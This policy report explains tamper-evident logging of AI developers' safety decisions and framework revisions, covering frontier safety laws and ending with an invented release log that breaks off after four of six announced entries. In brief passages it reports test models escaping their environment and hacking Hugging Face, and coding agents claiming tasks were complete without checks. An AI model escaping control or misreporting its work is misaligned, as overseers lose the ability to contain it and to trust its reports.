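# Tamper-evident records of safety decisions and policy changes at AI developers

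## What a tamper-evident record is and why AI developers are asked to keep one

A tamper-evident record is one in which a later change leaves a trace that a reader can find. The idea is older than today's AI systems. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), a paper on audit evidence for AI, cites earlier work on secure audit logs, as well as Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

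Tamper-evident records are particularly useful for AI developers because the developers themselves hold most of the evidence about whether they followed their own safety rules. The companies that train the most capable models test them for dangerous abilities, decide whether the results allow a release, and write the policy that governs the decision. They also sometimes rewrite that policy. To check later whether a company kept to its rules, an outsider has to establish both what the company decided and what its rules were when it made the decision.

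### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it does about the results. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Developers judge whether a model has reached a threshold by running evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do or tends to do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reproduces an example from OpenAI. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI must then have adequate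 safeguards in place before it deploys the model.

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. The practice spread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral of France, Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated. In its press release, the UK government highlighted the strongest promise, which was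 not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not sufficiently mitigate the risks.

Two provisions are directly relevant to record-keeping. The signatories accepted that their approaches might change, and promised to be open about the changes and the reasons for them "through public updates". They also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but the text doesn't specify what records a company must keep for anyone to make that assessment.

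Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. METR counted twelve with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The number was still twelve in September 2026, when Zhu (2026) collected every retrievable public version of these documents for *Silent Revision*. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, showed that six of the other eight had published nothing, while IBM had a summary of its existing practices and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the advocacy group Future of Life Institute compares nine leading developers, reports that Zhipu, now Z.ai, still had no framework in July 2026. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign at Seoul, had none either. The institute also told Mistral to publish a full framework.

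Having a framework is weak evidence that the framework is good. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

Developers also revise these documents. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4. Revision is reasonable in itself, since the Seoul text allows for it and the science is young. But the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came near a danger threshold. Readers need the old text to tell whether a revision weakened a policy or improved it. These changes also matter more now because laws in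 California and New York and a code of practice in the European Union attach duties to the documents.

Records made at the time of a decision also help outsiders check whether pressure influenced it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the opposite finding could have forced a costly slowdown. Gallagher quotes this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written on behalf of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' policies. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under the pressure. He may well be right, but an outsider could check this only against what the company's evaluators wrote before they knew how the decision would turn out.

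### The decision and the policy

AI developers need to record both their internal safety decisions and the text of their public safety frameworks. The decision record should show what the company tested, what it concluded, who approved the release and on what conditions. It should also include any waiver, meaning a recorded permission to depart from a normal requirement, with its scope and expiry date. For the safety framework, the developer needs to record the exact wording in force on each date.

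One example of a missing or disputed decision record comes from OpenAI. In May 2026, its former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, gave sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had once said the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, and that this was untrue. This is one witness's account in a contested case. A dated waiver naming the lawyer who approved it would have shown at the time whether the legal team had cleared the model.

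In early 2025, for example, Meta replaced version 1.1 of its public framework with a different file also labeled 1.1. Zhu compared the two and found that Meta had deleted a few words from the statement of scope, so that the framework no longer covered models that merely match the most advanced ones. Two people who had each downloaded "version 1.1" could therefore have disagreed in good faith about what Meta had promised.

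A record of safety decisions is much weaker without a record of policy changes, and vice versa. For example, if a developer released a model in March that broke its rules and then changed those rules by June, the release can look compliant to an auditor who reads only the June version.

Decision records of this kind are less common than one might expect. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imagined bank whose mortgage chatbot gives a customer unsuitable advice. Investigators want to know which version of the model was running, who approved it and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. According to the paper, in many real deployments this information is scattered across experiment trackers, software logs, configuration files and email threads. Developers keep a lot of technical data, but approvals and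 the reasons for them tend to stay in individual employees' email.

This report covers records of decisions made by the people and committees who run an AI company, which are separate from logs of what an AI system does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tamper-evident logs of AI agents' actions, so that people can reconstruct those actions after an incident.

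### Tamper-evident, tamper-proof and some related terms

A tamper-evident record can be changed, but the change will show, whereas a tamper-proof record cannot be changed at all. The paper seal under the lid of a medicine bottle is tamper-evident, because it stops no one from opening the bottle but tears if someone does. Tamper evidence is the realistic goal for company records, since the developer owns the computers and some administrator can nearly always edit a file on them. The developer can, however, set up its records so that an edited file no longer matches information held elsewhere. Ojewale and colleagues ask for entries that are "tamper evident or read only", but read-only is the weaker option because it protects a record only from people who can't switch the setting off.

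In an append-only log, people may add entries but may not change or remove them. It works like a bound ledger kept in ink, where a clerk corrects a mistake by adding a new entry below and leaving the wrong one legible. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of who created, changed or deleted what, and when. Ojewale and colleagues use the term more broadly, for a record that also links technical events to the approvals and waivers behind them.

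A changelog is the author's own list of what changed between versions of a document, so the author decides how much it reveals. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official web page for the commitments, has a changelog with two entries. One marks first publication, and the other, dated 7 February 2025, notes that further organisations were added to the list but does not name them. A redline is a copy of the document that marks every insertion and deletion since the previous version, though readers still have to work out which changes matter.

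A hash is a short fixed-length value that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one comma in the file changes the hash. Zhu published a hash for each framework in the collection. The two Meta files are both labeled 1.1, but their hashes begin with 9fa301d and 8f88ef3. Comparing the hashes takes a second and proves that the files differ, but it doesn't show where they differ or which came first.

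### Four ways a record can mislead

Alteration means changing an entry or a text after the fact, as Meta did when it replaced its file but kept the old label. Tamper-evident methods address this fault more directly than any other.

Backdating means giving an entry a date earlier than the day it was written. It can hide the order of events, which can matter a good deal. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, as Gallagher recounts, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and said that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. If xAI now produced a memo explaining that exemption, the memo would be a judgement about which models the test suits if it was written before anyone had seen the score, but an excuse if it was written afterwards. The date typed on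 the memo would not prove when it was written, because xAI could have backdated it.

Omission means that no one recorded an event, while selective disclosure means that the company recorded it but shows outsiders only the parts of the record that suit it. Omission calls for a rule about what people must write down, and selective disclosure calls for someone with a right to see the whole record. Outsiders may be unable to tell the two apart. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. The researchers found a published safety result that they could match to the model for 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by launch. They found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813. The companies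 may have tested some of those 813 privately, but a reader cannot tell whether a given model was never tested or did badly and had its results withheld.

Selective disclosure can be legitimate. The Seoul text lets companies withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and asks them to share more with governments and other trusted parties. But outsiders must then trust the company's choice of what to disclose. In February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model, which scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a test of abstract reasoning. When asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first pointed to those of the older model and later, according to Gallagher, said without giving results that further evaluations had confirmed the update was safe to launch.

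Protection against alteration does nothing about an entry that was wrong when someone wrote it. Take an invented log of two lines:

> On 3 March at 14:10, the test lead records that model M was below the threshold in its biological-risk evaluation. On 4 March at 09:30, the head of safety approves the release of model M.

A hash check may confirm that nobody has changed either line since it was written, but the entry of 3 March is still false if the test lead evaluated an earlier version of M than the one the company released. The log is also incomplete if the team ran the evaluation twice that day and entered only the lower score.

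Even a deletion can escape notice. *PerceptFence* (2026) describes a prototype for controlling what an AI assistant sees during screen sharing. The prototype includes a log that links its entries by hashes. The log's built-in check catches any modified or reordered entry among those that remain, but the paper acknowledges that it also accepts an empty log or one whose last entries have been deleted. If someone removed the approval of 4 March from such a log, the one remaining line would pass the check.

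### Who relies on the record

A board of directors needs to know whether the company follows the safety process that management describes. The South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman* covers an interview in which Helen Toner, the former director, accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Staff need to know something narrower, as Murati did, which is whether a clearance that a colleague mentions exists and came from someone with the authority to give it.

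*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists the evidence auditors would need to compare a company's conduct with its rules, including unredacted minutes of board and committee discussions. With those minutes, an auditor can look for releases that went ahead despite an unresolved objection and compare each deployment decision with the company's stated thresholds. The paper also calls for a cryptographic check that the model the company deployed is the one it tested, which would expose the false entry of 3 March.

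Regulators need to know whether the evidence a company hands over is the evidence it relied on. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says that California trusts developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies the means to check. Those public bodies therefore rely heavily on records written by the developers they are checking. Courts usually get involved even later, and have to establish who knew what, and when. In the Musk case, the lawyers worked with Murati's recollection of a conversation.

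The public has only what companies publish to judge whether a promise still stands and whether the company kept it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk but held that certain safeguards in its framework did not apply, because the wording was ambiguous. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to rule on such a dispute before a model ships. The critics could still make their case because OpenAI's wording was public and they could quote it.

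## Finding out what the law already requires

Four sets of rules now require AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and explain changes to them, but none requires developers to protect the underlying records against alteration. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are state laws. The fourth is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies join voluntarily. Keeping tamper-evident records is therefore optional, but it would help a developer prove that it met its legal deadlines.

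### Who the rules cover

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. The text, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), puts most of its duties on a "large frontier developer". That means a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the original text with wording close to California's. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. The law takes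 effect on 1 January 2027.

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three state laws as versions of one template, and many of their clauses are identical. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that only the Illinois law requires a yearly independent audit. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later.

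The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks. A provider can sign the EU's code of practice to show how it does this, or prove compliance some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not listed. The Act's rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

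### What each set of rules requires

The state entries below come from the texts of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The EU duties come from the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), and the EU fines come from Article 101 of the AI Act.

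| Rule | What developers must publish | What they must keep, and for how long | What a policy change needs | Redactions | Maximum penalty | Must they protect records against alteration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The framework; with each new frontier model, a report summarizing risk assessments and their results | The unredacted version of anything they redact, for 5 years | For a material change, the new text and a justification within 30 days | For trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal compliance; the developer must describe and justify them | $1 million per violation | No |
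| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (framework and audit from 2028) | As in California, plus a summary and redacted copy of the yearly audit report | As in California, plus the full audit report for as long as a model is deployed and 5 years more | As in California | As in California | As in New York | No |
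| EU code, Safety and Security chapter | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Documentation of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards, for 10 years after release; incident documentation, for 5 years; key decisions, with no period stated | For any change, a changelog with reasons, a version number and a date; access for the EU AI Office within 5 business days of approval | In the public summaries; the AI Office sees the framework unredacted | None in the code; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |

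The three state laws require a developer to keep an unredacted version for five years only if it redacted something from a document it published. If it publishes a framework in full and replaces it a year later, the laws don't require it to keep the old version or leave it online. The retention clause also doesn't specify when the five years begin. It doesn't cover the evaluation results, minutes and sign-offs behind a release, because developers publish only summaries of their assessments.

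A developer might not pay a penalty for losing the material either. California's penalty clause covers failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident and failing to follow one's own framework. Neither it nor New York's clause mentions failing to keep a record. An earlier version of the Illinois bill also penalizes missing an audit, but not losing a record. A state could argue that a redacted document is "compliant" only if the developer kept the original, but that stretches the wording. Even if a penalty applied, Gallagher doubts that California's $1 million maximum deters a company such as OpenAI, which was valued at $730 billion.

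The 30-day rule applies only to a "material" modification, and none of the three laws defines the word, so the developer first decides whether a change counts. A regulator would probably consider Meta's edit to the scope of its version 1.1 material, but a company could describe the same edit as tidying up. The EU code is stricter because it requires a changelog for every update, however small. But the full text goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

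Both deadlines also start from an event inside the company. Under the EU code, the five business days run from when an update is "confirmed", meaning that it has received the approvals required by the company's own procedures. In the states, the 30 days run from when the developer makes the change. An outsider cannot tell whether the company met either deadline without a reliable record of when that event happened, and a company that was late could alter the recorded date. A tamper-evident log would help a developer that had complied show that it met the deadline.

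The code comes closest to requiring a decision record. Signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment so that they can show them to the AI Office on request, but they may wait until then to compile this information in one place. This saves paperwork, but it means that the first complete account of a release decision might be written months after the release, when everyone knows how it turned out. One of the code's recitals warns of a similar danger with serious incidents. Relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident, so companies should document it beforehand. The same reasoning applies to release decisions.

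The code's transparency chapter does address the integrity of records, through a measure on "quality, integrity, and security of information" listed in AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But that chapter covers the general technical documentation that all providers of general-purpose models must prepare. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* shows that it leaves the extra documentation for models with systemic risk to the Safety and Security chapter.

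Regulators could help by keeping copies of developers' frameworks. New York's law sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services, which may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. If it did, the state could detect when a developer replaced an old version by comparing it with the copy on file. The EU AI Office can already keep copies, since it receives access to every update. But if a developer provides a link to a page it controls, the AI Office has independent evidence only if someone there saves the file.

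Developers can also make their own record-keeping legally enforceable. All three states require a framework to describe the company's internal governance practices, and a company that breaks its own framework violates the law. A developer whose framework says it logs every release decision in a tamper-evident form would have a legal duty to do so. It would also risk penalties that its competitors avoid.

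### Why the EU's logging rule does not cover release decisions

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs, but these cover the operation of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, score credit or control borders. Once the rules for them apply, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks, monitor the systems after they go on sale and trace how they functioned. For a system that identifies people remotely from their faces, for example, the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched and who verified the match.

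A log like this shows what a system did on a particular day. People make release decisions earlier, usually about a general-purpose model that other companies will build into many different systems. EU law treats models and systems separately, and a recital of the code confirms that the Safety and Security chapter concerns only models. If a bank builds a credit-scoring system on a developer's model, the Article 12 log might record each applicant the system scored, but not which evaluations the developer ran before release or who approved the release despite a worrying result.

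### The White House accord

The US federal government has no comparable law, but the largest companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's "What's In A Name?" (November 2026), an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as the term for AI in general, so the name does not limit the accord to future technology.

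Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. It also reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Because the accord is voluntary, a company that misses a date does not break the law. The January standards could still matter a good deal for record-keeping. Internal controls in other fields often determine who may approve a decision and who may later change an entry, and similar standards for safety decisions would fill a gap in all three state laws. A company that falsely claimed to have met the accord's standards could also violate SB 53, which prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

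### Anthropic's two documents

It can be hard to tell which of a developer's documents the law applies to. Less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control over them. Anthropic explained in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that it would use the framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what Anthropic believes best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

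Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, gives a further reason. The company wants to keep the policy focused on the measures it considers most important, rather than expand it to cover every legal obligation. The policy and SB 53 also define "catastrophic risk" differently. Under SB 53, it is a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The policy uses the term for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence, and leaves the statutory definition to separate compliance documents.

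Gallagher objects that the split puts the detailed promises where no one can enforce them. The compliance framework defines levels of risk but, in Gallagher's account, attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably conclude that Anthropic had followed the framework, because it is so easy to satisfy. But Gallagher also cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who says that SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength, since the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards.

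Anthropic's reason and Gallagher's objection are compatible. A company that can be fined for breaking its framework has an incentive to promise less in it, and if Anthropic had been limited to one document, that document might have promised as little as the compliance framework does. Keeping a separate voluntary policy at least keeps a more ambitious document public. But it weakens Anthropic's December 2025 claim that, under the law, companies could no longer quietly abandon their safety practices. Two months later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the commitment to pause development if Anthropic could not meet its safety thresholds. Anthropic made that change openly, but if the policy falls outside SB 53, the law did not require it to do so.

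Anyone deciding which text binds a developer should start with the document the developer names as its framework under SB 53. Failing to follow that document is itself a violation, and the 30-day rule applies when it changes. A detailed voluntary policy could arguably also count as a framework, whatever the developer calls it, because SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks".

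The ban on misleading statements also covers statements about more than the framework. Suppose a developer's voluntary policy promises an outside review of each risk report. Skipping the review probably does not break the law, but falsely announcing that it took place may well do so. Because the legal consequences of a breach depend on which document and version the company applied, a decision record should name both.

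### What OpenAI asked California to change

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to request changes to the law. The company wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. It proposed defining these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

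The request followed an incident in late July. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed this itself, and SB 53's disclosure rules did not apply.

Most kinds of "critical safety incident" under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The remaining kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer doesn't have to publish its report on a new model until it makes the model available to others. The law does require a summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets.

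OpenAI's proposal would therefore extend the law to an earlier stage of development, when developers make some of their most important safety decisions. A duty to monitor models in training would also produce more records, but the proposal, as Constantin describes it, would not change how developers have to keep them. A company could still discover an incident during training, write it up weeks later and leave no reliable evidence of when it found out.

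### A worked timeline

A hypothetical developer meets the definitions in all three states, has signed the EU code and uses one framework for all of them. On Monday 1 March 2027, its safety committee approves a weaker threshold for biological risk, which takes effect immediately. Two weeks later, the company releases a new frontier model in the United States and the EU.

| Day | Date | What falls due |
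|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | Nothing. None of the rules requires notice before the change takes effect. |
| 7 | 8 March | The EU AI Office must have access to the full updated framework, with a changelog, version number and date. |
| 14 | 15 March | With the new model, the company must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments. The AI Office must receive a fuller model report, or an interim one if it agrees to a delay. |
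| 30 | 31 March | The company must publish the changed framework and a justification on its website, under the California and New York laws. |
| About 90 at the latest | End of May | The next three-monthly summaries of risk from internal use go to state agencies, unless the company has a different schedule. |

These dates leave a gap from day 14 to day 30, when the public can read that the new model passed its risk assessment but may not be able to read the threshold the company applied. Someone who reads the framework on the company's website during those 16 days could still find the old, stricter version. The company would have broken no publication deadline, provided it made no misleading statement in the meantime.

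Illinois's timeline is less clear, because its duty to have a framework begins in 2028 but its clause on material changes has no start date of its own. A cautious developer would treat the clause as already in force, which takes no extra work because the same web page satisfies all three states. The disclosure statements that New York and Illinois require would not need updating, since they cover the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts rather than its safety thresholds. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* shows that New York requires a new statement early only if the model changes owner or the reported information changes materially.

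The day 30 entry would disappear if the company itself judged that the weaker threshold was not a material change. It would then publish nothing under the state laws, and only the AI Office would receive the changelog. If the threshold appeared only in a separate voluntary policy that fell outside the legal definition of a framework, the company would not have to report the change itself to anyone.

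## Deciding which safety decisions to record, and in what detail

Neither the EU code nor the state laws list the safety decisions a company should record, so a developer has to choose them itself. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues proposed in January 2026 is a useful starting point. They meant it for any organization that trains or uses a language model, including banks and hospitals, so an AI developer would need to select the parts relevant to safety decisions and add a few of its own.

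### Events at each stage of a model's life

In this design, the organization logs what happened to a model and what people decided about it at each stage, from its training data to its daily use.

| Stage | What happened to the model | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Sources of the training data, how the company filtered them, settings of the training run | Whether to start a large training run; exceptions for particular data sources; which versions to release |
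| Choosing an existing model to build on | Exact version, where the company got it, license terms | Who is responsible for the project; intended and excluded uses |
| Adapting and evaluating it | Data or instructions that changed the model; evaluation results and what they covered | Whether the model is ready, for which uses and on what conditions |
| Deploying it | Which version went live, where and when, with which settings and safeguards | Whether to go live; whether to start with a small group; who may change or withdraw the model |
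| Running it | Results of recurring checks, signs of changed behavior, incidents | How to respond to an incident; whether to approve an updated version |

The right-hand column matters most for safety decisions, but an auditor also needs enough of the middle column to know which model a decision was about and how the model was running. Ojewale and colleagues want companies to preserve only the technical settings that could plausibly explain a change in the model's behavior.

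A deployment entry should list the groups of users for whom each safeguard is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. For eleven months, the company's filters against bioweapons requests did not run on its exchanges with contractors. An entry that read "bioweapon filters on" could have been accurate for customers but not for contractors.

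Developers should also log decisions not to go ahead. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* suggests that auditors look for documented cases in which the safety framework stopped or materially changed a decision. If a company logs only approvals, an auditor cannot tell whether the framework has never stopped a release or nobody recorded the refusals.

A workable rule is to log any decision that allows or stops the training, internal use or release of a model, changes a safeguard, or makes an exception to the developer's safety framework.

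### Approvals, waivers and attestations

Ojewale and colleagues divide human decisions into approvals, waivers and attestations. An approval permits a step, such as using a dataset, deploying a version of a model or offering it to more users. A waiver permits an exception. An attestation is a person's statement that something is true, for example that an evaluation is complete or that a release complies with company policy. Each entry records the person responsible, the reasons or statement, the model or dataset concerned and any conditions, and links to supporting documents.

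Waivers need particular care because an exception with no end date can become normal practice. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of the company's former safety goals, describes an arrangement that resembles a waiver. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, could allow staff to use a new model internally before its alignment audit was complete, and usually would. The company then had to finish the audit and seek a second approval "within a reasonable period of time". Anthropic promised to examine these decisions in its risk reports, but in October 2026 it retired the goal that contained the arrangement. A waiver entry should give an exact expiry date, because "a reasonable period" doesn't establish when the permission ends.

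An attestation is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) studied the logs of 45 work sessions with AI coding agents. The agents marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing code, but for 186 of them (58%) the logs showed no test or other check between the edit and the claim. The figure doesn't show how often safety staff do the same, but the remedy of linking each attestation to its evidence, and marking it as unproven until it is linked, applies to people too.

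### The core fields and the prototype

In Ojewale and colleagues' design, every entry has fields for an entry number, the time, the system that produced the entry, the person or program responsible, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and other details. Two more fields hold hashes that chain each entry to the one before it, and an optional field holds a signature. A company or regulator can add stricter rules for particular uses, such as requiring an approval before any entry that marks a deployment as complete.

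The researchers also wrote a small open-source prototype in Python. It plugs into common training software and automatically logs the start and end of a run, each evaluation and each saved copy of the model. Once the model is in use, the prototype logs hashes of requests and responses, with at most a short preview of the text. People record their own decisions through a separate tool, entering the responsible person, the reasons, the scope and any conditions. The company chooses which of these are compulsory. An auditor can then run a check that reports the first log entry that does not match its hash.

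The prototype covers only part of the design. It has no access controls or encryption, so a company with sensitive entries would have to add them. Users enter who is responsible for a decision, and the paper leaves signatures to "stronger deployments", so an entry is weak evidence of who made the decision. The prototype shows that the software is easy to add, but not that busy staff would fill in the entries properly. The researchers leave studies of how developers and auditors use such logs to future work.

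An AI developer would also need two fields that the shared set lacks: the version of the safety framework that applied, with the relevant threshold, and any objection that remained when the decision was made. Staff could put both in the space for details, but they are more likely to leave something out of an open text box than out of a compulsory field.

### What an auditor would want to find

The internal audit paper asks for the minutes that show who disagreed with a release, and also for the raw logs of red-teaming, in which testers try to get past a model's safeguards. With the attacks and responses, an auditor can judge whether the company fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the prompts the testers used. The auditor would also check whether evaluators tried hard enough to draw out dangerous abilities, so the record should include the tools and the number of attempts they gave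 the model.

Some companies already collect internal criticism. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company asks staff for feedback on each draft risk report, especially on weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The feedback goes with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide, and afterwards to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. This is good practice because the decision-makers see the criticism as well as the conclusion. But the drafters may also revise the report in response, so readers of the final version may not learn what the critics said. The decision record should therefore keep the feedback as a separate document.

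The paper's check that the company deployed the model it tested could be as simple as comparing two hashes. The company hashes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, when it runs the evaluation and again at release. If the hashes differ, someone changed the model in between.

However, hashes that match at release don't prove which model the servers run a month later. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs in its live service come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all model outputs in its internal traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. A check like this could eventually let a deployment entry cover the whole time a model is in use, not just its release.

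### Six entries for an invented release

Suppose a developer is preparing to release a model called Heron. Version 2.1 of the developer's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a biological weapon. The framework also requires a full evaluation of the exact model version the developer will release.

The log below covers the release. Dates are in 2027 and times are in UTC. The codes in the third column are the first characters of a hash of Heron's weights. Every entry also includes the framework version and the name of the biological threshold. A real log would give each person's name as well as their role.

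| Entry | Time and person | Model | Decision or finding | Reasons, conditions and objections | Linked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluation plan | 5 April, 09:40, evaluation lead | 7c41 | Run a 300-task biology test twice. A score of 60% or more in either run means that Heron has reached the threshold. | Testers will switch off Heron's refusals, to measure what it is able to do. | Hash of the task list |
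| 2. Result | 14 April, 16:05, evaluation lead | 7c41 | Run 1: 156 tasks completed (52%). Run 2: 171 tasks completed (57%). | In run 2, the test software crashed on 11 tasks, which count as failures. | Hashes of the full outputs of both runs |
| 3. Threshold conclusion | 16 April, 11:20, head of safety | 7c41 | Heron is below the threshold. | Both scores are under 60%. One evaluator objects that run 2 would reach 60.7% if Heron had completed the 11 crashed tasks. The head of safety considers it unlikely that Heron would have completed all 11. | Entries 1 and 2; the written objection |
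| 4. Waiver | 20 April, 15:30, head of safety | d09e | The company may release Heron without a full evaluation of the final version. | Engineers retrained Heron slightly after the test, to reduce needless refusals. The waiver covers business customers only and expires on 20 May, when a full evaluation is due. | Result of a 50-task recheck: 27 completed (54%) |
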